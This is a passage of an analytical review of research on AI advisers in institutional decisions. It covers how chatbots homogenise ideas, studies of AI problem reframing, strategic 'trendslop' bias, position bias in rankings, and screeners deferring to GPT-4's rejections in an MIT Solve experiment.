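The participants were 1,053 first-year undergraduates at Bocconi University in Milan. The researchers assigned whole classes to causal-reasoning training, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. The training was a short game of twelve questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold and say when it would not. Untrained students answered the same questions without explanations or feedback.

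All of them then advised the university, in about 180 words, on how to get its 144,000 alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. Three of twenty trained master's students rated each answer from 1 to 5 for awareness and for usage, without knowing which group it came from. The paper's abstract calls these raters experts. Three people senior to the raters, including a marketing professor, wrote model answers for comparison.

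The researchers used a language model to extract the ideas from each answer, and embeddings to measure how far apart those ideas were. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to students who had neither training nor ChatGPT.

| | Rating | Number of ideas | Diversity within an answer | Distance from other students' ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
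| ChatGPT only | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Both | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

In this trial, training students to ask why made their ideas more diverse but did not improve their ratings. Access to ChatGPT raised ratings by 0.86 points on the five-point scale and brought answers closer to the three model answers, but had little effect on diversity. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT kept the diversity that came with training and also got the higher ratings.

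The gains from training are less certain than the paper's significance tests imply. Each group contained only three or four classes, so one lively class could have shifted its group's average. The researchers calculated their margins of error from about 50 smaller clusters of students, which doesn't fully account for similarities among classmates.

The last column does not rule out homogenisation either. It compares each student's ideas with those of everyone else in the trial, about half of whom had no ChatGPT. The ideas of students with ChatGPT could have become more like one another and less like the rest, and the two changes would cancel out.

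When Asirvatham and colleagues compared answers that were similar in other measured respects, they found that evaluators had given about 0.3 points less to those one standard deviation further from other students' ideas. Answers that explained mechanisms or stated when a proposal would fail also scored lower. The rubric probably explains much of this, because it rewarded conventional marketing such as email campaigns, LinkedIn groups, anniversary collections and discounts. A student who argued that alumni have no use for hoodies and that the university should offer them something else could expect low marks for reach.

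If a committee scores proposals with a standard rubric, its shortlist could therefore lose any range gained earlier. The rubric also frames the problem, because it defines a good answer before anyone has proposed one. Still, the low marks don't show that the raters missed good ideas. The unusual proposals may have been worse, and nobody tested them to see what alumni would buy.

The raters also agreed with each other more about answers written with ChatGPT (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about answers from students with neither aid (0.28). Committees may likewise find AI-assisted proposals easier to agree on, whether or not the proposals are better.

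### Rival framings from AI

An AI adviser could also suggest more ways to frame a problem. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, argue that people can examine only a few versions of a problem at once and tend to rush towards solutions, while a language model can search more widely and suggest framings they would miss. The mower company could ask for five different explanations of its falling profits, each with the evidence that would count against it. Sabbah and Li also warn of bias, invented facts and over-reliance, and want people to keep the final judgement. They illustrate their proposal with two cases but do not test it.

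The best evidence for their view comes from *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment with 348 people who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched crowdfunding videos for two start-ups, listed the pros and cons of each and predicted which would succeed. The start-up selling a water-filter bottle did well, and the one selling a charging device failed. Some participants, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per start-up.

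People with the chatbot covered more categories of consideration, such as costs, market size and ease of imitation, with fewer points in each. Their lists were also less like the average participant's. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons under the same categories they later used to score breadth, which may explain why these results seem to be the opposite of INSEAD's. The experiment shows that an AI adviser set up with a good checklist gets people to cover more of it, though a printed checklist might have done the same. The average included people without the chatbot, so chatbot users could have differed from it while resembling one another.

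Broader lists did not clearly lead to better predictions. About 65 percent of people with the chatbot picked the successful start-up, compared with 58 percent of those without it. With samples of this size, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 18. Everyone judged the same pair of start-ups, so a different pair could have given a different result.

In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether LLMs help designers reframe problems. They gave 280 designers a problem, such as an office whose staff like to eat lunch together but are now too many to agree on a place. Each designer had to find new ways of seeing the problem and submit the two most novel and useful. Some worked alone, while others got ready-made framings from GPT-4o, chatted with it freely or used it in a nine-step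 procedure. Fifteen designers who understood reframing well then rated each participant's favorite framing.

On average, the framings produced with AI were no more novel or useful than those produced without it. Many participants said the model had helped them see more perspectives, but 31 of the 218 who used it complained that its ideas weren't novel. Shin and colleagues also conclude that AI widened the gap between designers who understood reframing well and those who did not, because they found a significant difference in novelty between them only among AI users. But the AI groups included 61 of the stronger designers and the unaided group only 18, so the study could easily have missed a similar gap among unaided designers.

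The study doesn't measure the range of framings, which matters more to a committee that wants to compare several. If a designer used the model to find six good framings of the lunch problem but submitted only two, the study didn't count the other four. Both this study and the start-up experiment used GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable, so both studies may understate how well AI can now reframe a problem.

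## Asking AI to generate options

Suppose the hospital decides that its problem is how much time doctors spend typing. Somebody has to list ways to reduce it, and the usual method is to call a meeting. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, believed that people think of about twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists soon found that people think of more ideas when they work alone.

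### Production blocking

In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block, three psychologists at Yale, compared groups of four students with sets of four who worked alone. They merged each set's lists of ideas and deleted the duplicates. The merged lists held nearly twice as many ideas as the groups produced.

Brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of this loss to group members having to take turns speaking, which psychologists call production blocking. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone, while lights showed them when someone else was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked. People who are waiting may forget an idea, decide it isn't worth mentioning, or rehearse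 it instead of thinking of another. Diehl and Stroebe also tested whether people hold back for fear of being judged or leave the work to others, and found smaller effects.

A chatbot removes this limit, because five committee members can each consult one at the same time. Members can also remove it without AI by writing their lists alone before they meet. The fair comparison for an AI adviser is therefore with people working alone, and most experiments on AI idea generation use that comparison.

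An AI adviser can generate ideas far more cheaply than people can. Terwiesch and colleagues cite standard estimates that each idea costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time, travel and overheads.

AI-generated ideas can be good. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans how likely they were to buy each of 400 proposed products for students. On a scale where 100 percent means every rater would definitely buy, ideas that MBA students had written alone in 2021 averaged 40 percent. GPT-4's ideas averaged 46 percent with a plain prompt and 49 percent when the prompt included six successful ideas from earlier classes. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. Better writing doesn't explain its higher scores, since the students' ideas scored no higher after a language model rewrote them in GPT-4's style. However, other raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly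 less novel than the students'.

### Why users of one model get similar ideas

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. People who ask the same model the same question therefore draw from the same distribution of answers.

Suppose two hospitals each ask the same model for one way to reduce typing. The model suggests dictation software 60 percent of the time and each of four other options 10 percent of the time. The chance that both hospitals get the same suggestion is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.36 + 4 × 0.01, or 40 percent. If all five options were equally likely, the chance would be 20 percent.

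A model is more likely to repeat itself across separate conversations than within one, where the earlier ideas can steer it away from repeats. Terwiesch and colleagues found that diversity fell sharply when they collected ideas from GPT-4o one per session instead of in a long list. Five committee members who each ask for one idea may therefore get a narrower range than one member who asks for five. Users also tend to word their questions alike, a pattern Lennart Meincke and two co-authors noticed among ChatGPT users, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

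Training can make a model's most common suggestions even more common. If it raised dictation software's share to 80 percent and halved the shares of the other four options, the two hospitals would get the same suggestion 65 percent of the time, although the model could still produce all five. Researchers have often blamed the last stages of training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. People may prefer familiar answers, so the model would learn to give those answers more often.

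In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the similarity among AI answers to an earlier stage of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and only then train it on preferences or rewards. Fortier and colleagues took four models whose intermediate versions are public and sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. After the first round of fine-tuning, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7. Preference training and the stage after it raised the average only modestly.

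To test whether the model's favoured answers came from its fine-tuning examples, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the test topics. The model still favoured particular comparisons for most of those topics. After the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and still called time a river in 48 percent of its answers. When they instead added one example of a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison's share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. The model adopted the sandwich comparison only after they had repeated the example five to seven times.

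Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences that a model acquired in pretraining. They tested one small model on metaphors for five topics, so their conclusion may not hold for a large model asked about hospital staffing. Pretraining also can't explain everything, because models from a single company differ widely. When Terwiesch and colleagues compared models on the student products, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 for diversity (1 minus the mean pairwise similarity), while its o3-mini scored 0.50, partly because o3-mini kept proposing desk organisers.

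The remaining cause of a narrower range of options is that users may anchor on the AI's first suggestion. Doshi and Hauser (2024) name this risk in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, but most experiments can't distinguish anchoring from copying. The distinction matters because a committee member who has copied one idea can still think of others, whereas one who is anchored may not be able to.

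### Do different models give different ideas?

If convergence came only from using the same model, institutions could avoid it by using different ones. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this with 22 models and 102 people in *We're Different, We're the Same*, published in a journal in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. Their main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the result.

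The models and the people took three standard creativity tests. They listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork, wrote chains of up to 20 words in which each word prompted the next, and named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Wenger and Kenett used embeddings to measure the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the complete responses of each pair of models and each pair of people.

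| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were about as original as people's when judged individually, but they were much more similar to one another. Some of the similarity could come from phrasing, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the first test using only one-word answers. The gap shrank by about half but remained, at 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. They also found that answers from five models in Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than answers from unrelated developers' models.

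The reported statistical significance is misleadingly high because seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. But the gap is large on all three tests, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual model.

Shared training data is an obvious explanation. Emily Wenger told Duke University that commercial models have all learned from the same internet and have the same goal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgement, adds that developers use similar designs and fine-tuning methods. If Fortier and colleagues are right about pretraining, overlapping web text would be enough to make rival models tend towards many of the same answers.

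Researchers have sometimes overstated how complete the convergence is. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" in which models from many developers repeat themselves and each other. They reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models, collecting 50 answers from each, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, and dozens of rarer images also appeared. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

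Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the measure counts answers as similar merely because they share a topic. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions. Any two answers about time will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but without human answers to the same questions, nobody can say how much of it is specific to AI. Wenger and Kenett did collect human answers, so their study is the better evidence.

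One result seems to contradict theirs. Terwiesch and colleagues mixed 25 product ideas from each of four models made by different companies. The mixture scored 0.763 for diversity, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas, a difference small enough to be chance. About a quarter of the pairs in the mixture come from the same model. If those pairs are excluded, the published averages imply that two ideas from different companies' models differed by about 0.77, the same as two students' ideas.

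The two studies may have reached different results because they asked for lists of different lengths. Terwiesch and colleagues asked each model for 100 ideas at a time, which pushes it well past its most typical answers. Two of the creativity tests asked for no more than 20 words. If length explains the difference, rival models' first suggestions overlap the most, and a manager who reads only the top three would gain little from consulting a second model. Nobody has tested this directly, and the tasks differ in other ways too.

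### Stories, toys and business ideas

Models can give repetitive ideas without making their users' work repetitive, because people may edit or ignore what they get. In an early study of this, Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories, some of whom could get story ideas from a language model. Evaluators judged the assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative. But the assisted stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get less variety.

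Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found a more extreme case when they reanalysed five experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. Participants had done small creative tasks, such as inventing a toy from a brick and a fan, with or without ChatGPT. The original analysis had found that ChatGPT improved the ideas, and the reanalysis examined how much they overlapped. In the toy task, 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", the Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports. Every idea in the human-only group was unique.

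Across the five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same ideas with different comparison groups and measures. One experiment showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that its task was so constrained that even people working without AI had little room to differ. The toy task was far less constrained, with almost unlimited ways to combine a brick and a fan and no practical reason to prefer one.

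To check whether the pattern held beyond their student products, Terwiesch and colleagues applied the same measures to four sets of ideas from three earlier studies. In every set, the AI's ideas were more alike than people's.

| Task | Model | Similarity of people's ideas | Similarity of AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Problems a circular economy could solve | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
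| Solutions to those problems | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences of unlikely events | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Unusual uses for an object | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The ranges cover different prompts. The gap in the last row is tiny. This would fit the view that fine-tuning makes a model repeat certain answers more often, since GPT-3 was an older model with less fine-tuning, but the task was also different.

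The two circular-economy rows come closest to the options an institution might consider. Boussioux and colleagues ran a contest for businesses that reuse materials, and compared the crowd's entries with ideas that a person obtained from GPT-4. Evaluators rated the AI-generated ideas higher for strategic viability and lower for novelty. The reanalysis used 54 human ideas and 30 from GPT-4, and the AI ideas were more alike than the human ones under all six prompting methods. The human ideas were also fairly similar to each other, with a similarity of 0.38, probably because everyone worked on the same theme.

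Except for the stories and toys, these figures describe what a model produced, sometimes with a person guiding it. They don't show what a group would have submitted after discussing and rewriting the ideas.

It is also unclear how many good ideas the narrower range leaves out. In the student-product data, the less a student's idea resembled GPT-4's nearest idea, the less likely raters were to say they would buy it. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that the students and GPT-4 had produced exactly the same number of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. A few of the unusual ideas that only students proposed may still have been valuable to particular buyers, which an average rating would hide.

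### Two meta-analyses

Two teams have combined results from experiments on people who work with AI. Both found that it reduces diversity, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than two. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an effect of −0.86 on diversity. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an effect of 0.33 on homogenisation, so its positive sign also means less diversity.

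Both figures are in standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, an effect of 0.33 means a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work is closer to the rest than a randomly chosen unaided piece is 59 percent of the time. With an effect of 0.86, this rises to 73 percent, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference.

The larger estimate rests on only six observations from four studies, while the smaller one rests on 61 effects from 19 studies. One outlier also contributes a lot to the larger estimate, and Holzner and colleagues get −0.66 without it. Their 95 percent interval for the larger estimate runs from −1.33 to −0.40, but their method tends to make intervals too narrow when there are so few observations. Using the same standard error with a t distribution, the usual correction for small samples, gives an interval from −1.47 to −0.25, which includes the smaller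 estimate.

One of the four studies may not belong there either. It compared short stories by 59 people with stories by 60 language models. Its title and the way Holzner and colleagues list it elsewhere suggest that the people didn't work with AI. Raw AI output would probably be more uniform than stories people wrote with AI help, so including the study could exaggerate the effect.

The choice of tasks also affects how much homogenisation a review finds. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the preprint of the larger analysis, found stronger homogenisation when people had to generate ideas within a defined subject than in open-ended tests such as listing uses for a brick. An average that includes many open-ended tests will therefore be lower. Holzner and colleagues' four studies covered stories, research proposals and business concepts, and their literature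 search ended in May 2025.

Expressing gaps in standard deviations can itself create differences between studies. One researcher may score every pair of ideas, while another first averages each idea's similarity to a hundred others. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the scores, so the same gap looks larger. In the reanalysis by Terwiesch and colleagues, gaps ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations.

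The smaller estimate is better supported as an average. The effect is probably larger than 0.33 when an institution asks staff to propose options for a specific problem, because de Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenisation in tasks of that kind.

### When AI did not make ideas more alike

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI suggestions made people's ideas more diverse. The 844 volunteers, many of them creative professionals, proposed unusual uses for a tyre, a shoe and three other objects. Before answering, the control group saw the six most recent ideas from earlier participants as examples. In the other groups, ideas from ChatGPT replaced a few or many of these, with or without an AI label.

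When people saw many AI examples, the group's ideas were more diverse than the control group's. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the effect was 0.31 when the researchers labelled the examples and 0.26 when they did not. Seeing only a few AI examples had little effect. The AI examples did not make individual ideas more or less creative.

The design explains much of the difference from the other studies. Each participant's idea became an example for the next ones, in chains of 20 people. In the control group, ideas grew more alike as the chain went on, but this didn't happen when participants saw many AI examples. The study therefore compared people who saw a mixture of human and AI ideas with people who saw only each other's. This comparison doesn't cover people working alone, who were the usual baseline in the other studies. Participants also read ideas that the researchers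 had collected from ChatGPT in advance, then wrote their own, rather than questioning ChatGPT themselves.

A committee whose members listen to each other resembles that control group more than it resembles 100 people writing alone. An AI adviser's suggestions could widen the committee's range of options because they come from outside the conversation. But if every committee used the same adviser, the committees could still become more like one another. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that AI suggestions can widen a group's range, but it did not test whether they make separate groups more alike.

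Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied advice instead of inventions. They gave 200 American adults real dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was prompted to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed text of considerations written by AI. Everyone then wrote advice in their own words, with pasting disabled.

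Participants' advice resembled their own chat, in both wording and meaning, more than it resembled another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. After the chat, participants also gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and status, relative to the comparison group, but this shift had faded by the next task. The researchers detected no convergence in the advice, which is surprising because each model's replies to different people were nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90. The participants' own messages had a similarity of only 0.49 to 0.56.

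The comparison group limits what can be concluded from this result. Its members all read the same AI text for a given dilemma, which could have made their advice more alike too. If so, the chats may have homogenised advice about as much as the fixed text did, and the study would not have detected it. With 50 people in each group, spread over three dilemmas, it could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result makes sense if homogenisation depends on the user's task. People who ask for a toy idea and submit what they get will converge on similar ideas, such as the Breeze Castle, while people who have to explain their own view after a conversation have more reason to add their own thinking.

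### From toys to policy options

The experiments give everyone the same short brief. Two hospitals would describe different budgets, buildings and staff shortages, and an AI adviser that received those details could give them different options. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how similar the options would become across institutions. They are a better guide to what happens within a single institution when committee members paste the same memo into a chatbot.

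People working alone in these experiments also produce unusually varied ideas, because there is no standard way to make a toy from a brick and a fan. Staff in institutions, by contrast, look for options close to what they already do, and most of the managers Nutt studied had developed only one. A hospital that was going to consider only new records systems would therefore have a wider range of options if an AI also suggested clerks and dictation software.

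Nothing is lost if an idea for a story or toy is bad, whereas a policy has to be legal, affordable and acceptable to staff. These limits leave people fewer ways to differ, and if they exclude enough options, AI has little diversity left to reduce. De Rooij and Biskjaer's results suggest otherwise for moderately constrained tasks. The circular-economy contest had a theme and a test of viability, and the AI ideas were clearly more alike there, but the reanalysis covered only a few dozen ideas, which no company had to carry out. It is reasonable to expect homogenisation in policy options too, though it may not be as strong as in the toy experiment.

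Average similarity scores don't show an institution which kinds of option are missing. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested how well prompts can push models towards unusual solutions. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the solutions from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. A hospital that asked several models how to reduce typing might be offered dictation software, automatic summaries and a new patient app, and still need someone to suggest getting rid of half the forms.

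## Asking AI to rank and recommend

The hospital now has five ways to cut the time doctors spend typing: buying a records system from one of three vendors, hiring clerks, or scrapping half the compulsory forms. A manager pastes the documents on each option into a chatbot, asks it to score the options out of ten on three criteria, and sends the three with the highest totals to the board. The scores below are invented.

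| Option | Evidence supplied | Doctors' time saved | Low cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's system | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 |
| Vendor B's system | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Vendor C's system | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Fewer forms | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Hire clerks | 5 | 7 | 3 | 15 |

The board will compare three records systems, so the list has gone from three kinds of option to one. Scrapping forms is no longer on the list, though nobody decided it was a bad idea. It costs least and saves doctors as much time as the best of the systems, so it would have come first on those two criteria alone. It scored badly on evidence because vendors supply brochures and case studies for their systems, and nobody produces similar material for scrapping forms.

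Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe the same problem in research funding. They imagine two projects. One studies AI news systems in a language with few speakers, and its researcher has no data set or partner yet. The other studies a widely used English-language system. A panel can reasonably call the English-language project more feasible. But if panels choose the readier project in every round, nobody ever funds the groundwork in the smaller language.

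A summary can have the same effect as a score. If the manager asks for one page on the five options, the model may give each vendor a paragraph and reduce the forms to a line about "process improvements". The board might not realise that the forms were an option.

Institutions rarely notice a mistake at this step, because they see results only for the options they kept. If the hospital buys a system that fails, it will see the failure, but it won't see whether scrapping forms would have worked better.

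An AI adviser can rank a good option low for several reasons, and each calls for a different check. If the model is consistently biased toward technology, it will rank the forms low however the manager asks. If the forms ranked low because they came late in the list, or because of how the manager worded the request, shuffling the list or rephrasing the request will change the result. In either case, the option is dropped only if the manager accepts the model's suggestion.

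### Fashionable strategies

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) looked for standing preferences in language models by making them choose between opposing business strategies on seven issues. A company could make a distinctive product or a cheap standard one (differentiation or commoditisation), use technology to help workers or to replace them (augmentation or automation), and plan for the long or the short term. The other four choices concerned centralisation, competition with rivals, radical innovation, and whether to explore new business or exploit the old.

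*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. They expected the answers to vary if the models were responding to the details of each case. Instead, the models usually took the same side, mostly favouring differentiation, augmentation and the long term. The researchers attributed this to training text in which some management terms have good associations and others have bad ones.

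A model that favours differentiation would recommend the battery mower over the cheaper plant to the lawnmower company with falling profits. This is good advice if the product is dated, but the model would recommend the same thing if costs had risen, when it would be poor advice.

Rewording the prompt or asking for pros and cons often left the preference in place. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced it only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study.

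Uniform answers don't by themselves show that the models were wrong, particularly when a scenario gives few details. Suppose planning for the long term is right for 70 percent of companies, and the scenario doesn't indicate which kind this one is. An adviser who always recommends the long term will be right 70 percent of the time, while one who recommends it at random in 70 percent of cases will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A sensible human consultant with so little information would also give every company the same answer.

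The researchers reply that they added context and the answers hardly changed. That reply is convincing if the added facts should have reversed the answer, as when a company sells salt to customers who care only about price. It is much weaker if the facts were mostly background, such as the firm's size and industry. Real consultations also differ from these simulations because a manager can supply the company's accounts, object and ask again. But many managers end by asking which of two plans to choose, and so set up a forced choice themselves.

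### When the answer is "do both"

ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one. This seems to avoid narrowing the options, but Romasanta and colleagues warn executives against hybrid strategies that lack focus.

Suppose the mower company has $20 million to invest. Developing a battery mower would cost $18 million, and moving to a cheaper plant would cost $12 million. If the company follows the advice and spends $10 million on each, it will finish neither. The board also stops comparing the two options and is left with a blend that nobody has costed. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary suggests treating such an answer as a warning sign and analysing the risks and benefits of each option separately.

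"Do both" is good advice when the options don't compete for the same money or staff, as with hiring clerks and scrapping forms. A language model can't determine whether they compete unless somebody has given it details of the budget.

### Order and wording

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two similar chatbot answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 65 percent of cases, and when it switched, it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-3.5, an older model, chose the same answer both times in 46 percent.

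These choices were deliberately close, and a model would reverse its choice less often between a good option and a bad one. But the cut-off for a shortlist often falls among options with close scores. In the hospital's table, one point separates vendor C from the forms. If staff list the obvious options first, a bias towards the top of the list will also favour familiar options.

Although the models Zheng tested are long out of date, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI explanations of forecasts, still lists position bias among the known weaknesses of AI judges. It also cites evidence that these judges are less reliable when a judgement requires deep expertise or checking numbers, as many of a hospital's questions about a records system do.

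A prompt's wording can affect a model's bias in ways that are hard to predict. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models read a post about AI and estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged Anthropic, the model's developer. The effect varied strongly between plain, formal and casual versions of the prompt, and came mainly from the casual one. A manager who tested only the formal version could have concluded that the model had little bias.

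Asking a model to explain its choice can change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested models on risky choices. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most of the conversational models chose more like a perfectly rational agent. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often made them less rational than asking for the short one. Claude 4.5 Haiku became less rational with either kind of explanation. A manager who asks for a ranking with reasons may therefore get a different shortlist from one who asks only for a ranking, even if both give the model the same documents.

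Asking an AI several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove position bias if the options stay in the same order each time.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily people follow a model's rejections, using real proposals. MIT Solve, which funds start-ups with a social purpose, received 531 applications to its 2024 challenge on health equity. Its staff usually reject about half at a first screening. The researchers picked 48 of the 531 at random and had 228 people screen them, of whom 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 were students or recent graduates. They had two and a half minutes per proposal, on a timer.

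The screeners applied MIT Solve's usual five criteria. Three are mostly factual: whether the applicant has a prototype, whether the proposal addresses the challenge, and whether it uses technology. At the hospital, a technology requirement would rule out both clerks and fewer forms as options. The other two criteria require judgement: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

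GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals. There were three screening conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with written reasons. Each person screened some proposals under one condition and others under a second. The table shows the share of proposals that screeners passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners saw no recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
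|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a criterion of judgement | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All proposals | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The result in the second row is the least certain, because the effect of a bare recommendation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences in how strict the screeners were.

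A recommendation to reject moved screeners by 20 to 32 percentage points, while a recommendation to pass moved them by only 10. But screeners already passed 78 percent of the proposals that GPT-4 favoured, which left little room for an increase. The recommendation to pass closed 47 percent of the remaining gap to full agreement with GPT-4. On criteria that required judgement, the recommendation to reject closed 27 percent of the gap without reasons and 42 percent with them. By this measure, screeners deferred to recommendations to pass at least as much as to recommendations to reject on those criteria.

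The overall pass rate fell because GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 proposals, many of which unaided screeners would have passed. The number of rejections depended on a threshold that the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 estimated how likely each proposal was to meet each criterion, and the researchers counted anything below 75 percent as a failure so that more than half the proposals would be rejected. A lower threshold would have turned some rejections into passes and might have raised the pass rate above that of the unaided screeners.

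MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application independently and discuss it only if they disagree. The experiment's pass rates show how AI advice could weaken this safeguard. When GPT-4 rejects a proposal on a criterion that calls for judgement, two unaided screeners would both reject it about 6 percent of the time, and so never discuss it. This rises to 19 percent if they see GPT-4's recommendation alone, and to 31 percent if they also see its written reasons. These are minimum figures, because some proposals are weaker than others and two screeners are more likely to agree on those.

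Screeners in all three conditions could open an AI-generated summary of each proposal. Even the comparison group therefore had some AI help, so the experiment does not show what effect the summaries had.

### What written reasons add

GPT-4's reasons made a difference only when it had rejected a proposal on a criterion that required judgement, where they lowered the pass rate by a further 12 points. A reader can check whether a proposal lacks a prototype, but a paragraph on why it doesn't deserve a reviewer's time is harder to refute in two and a half minutes.

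Outside judges later rated the proposals, which gave the researchers a measure of quality. Successive versions of the paper agree that adding reasons did not help screeners choose better proposals than a bare recommendation did. They differ on whether screeners who saw reasons did better than those without AI. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did. In the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with reasons did not, according to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. (Wright calls the evaluators experienced, but 113 of the 228 were undergraduates on a business course.)

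Experts rated some of the proposals that GPT-4 rejected highly. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners who saw only GPT-4's recommendation overruled these rejections 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for screeners who also saw its reasons. GPT-4 rejected only 28 proposals in total, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. The conference paper adds that reasons may make people reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, but describes the evidence for this as only suggestive of concern.

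Screeners who clicked around an application more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it gave reasons for failing the application on a factual criterion, but less likely to when it rejected the application on a criterion that required judgement without giving reasons. Screeners chose how much to click, so neither pattern shows that closer reading changed their minds.

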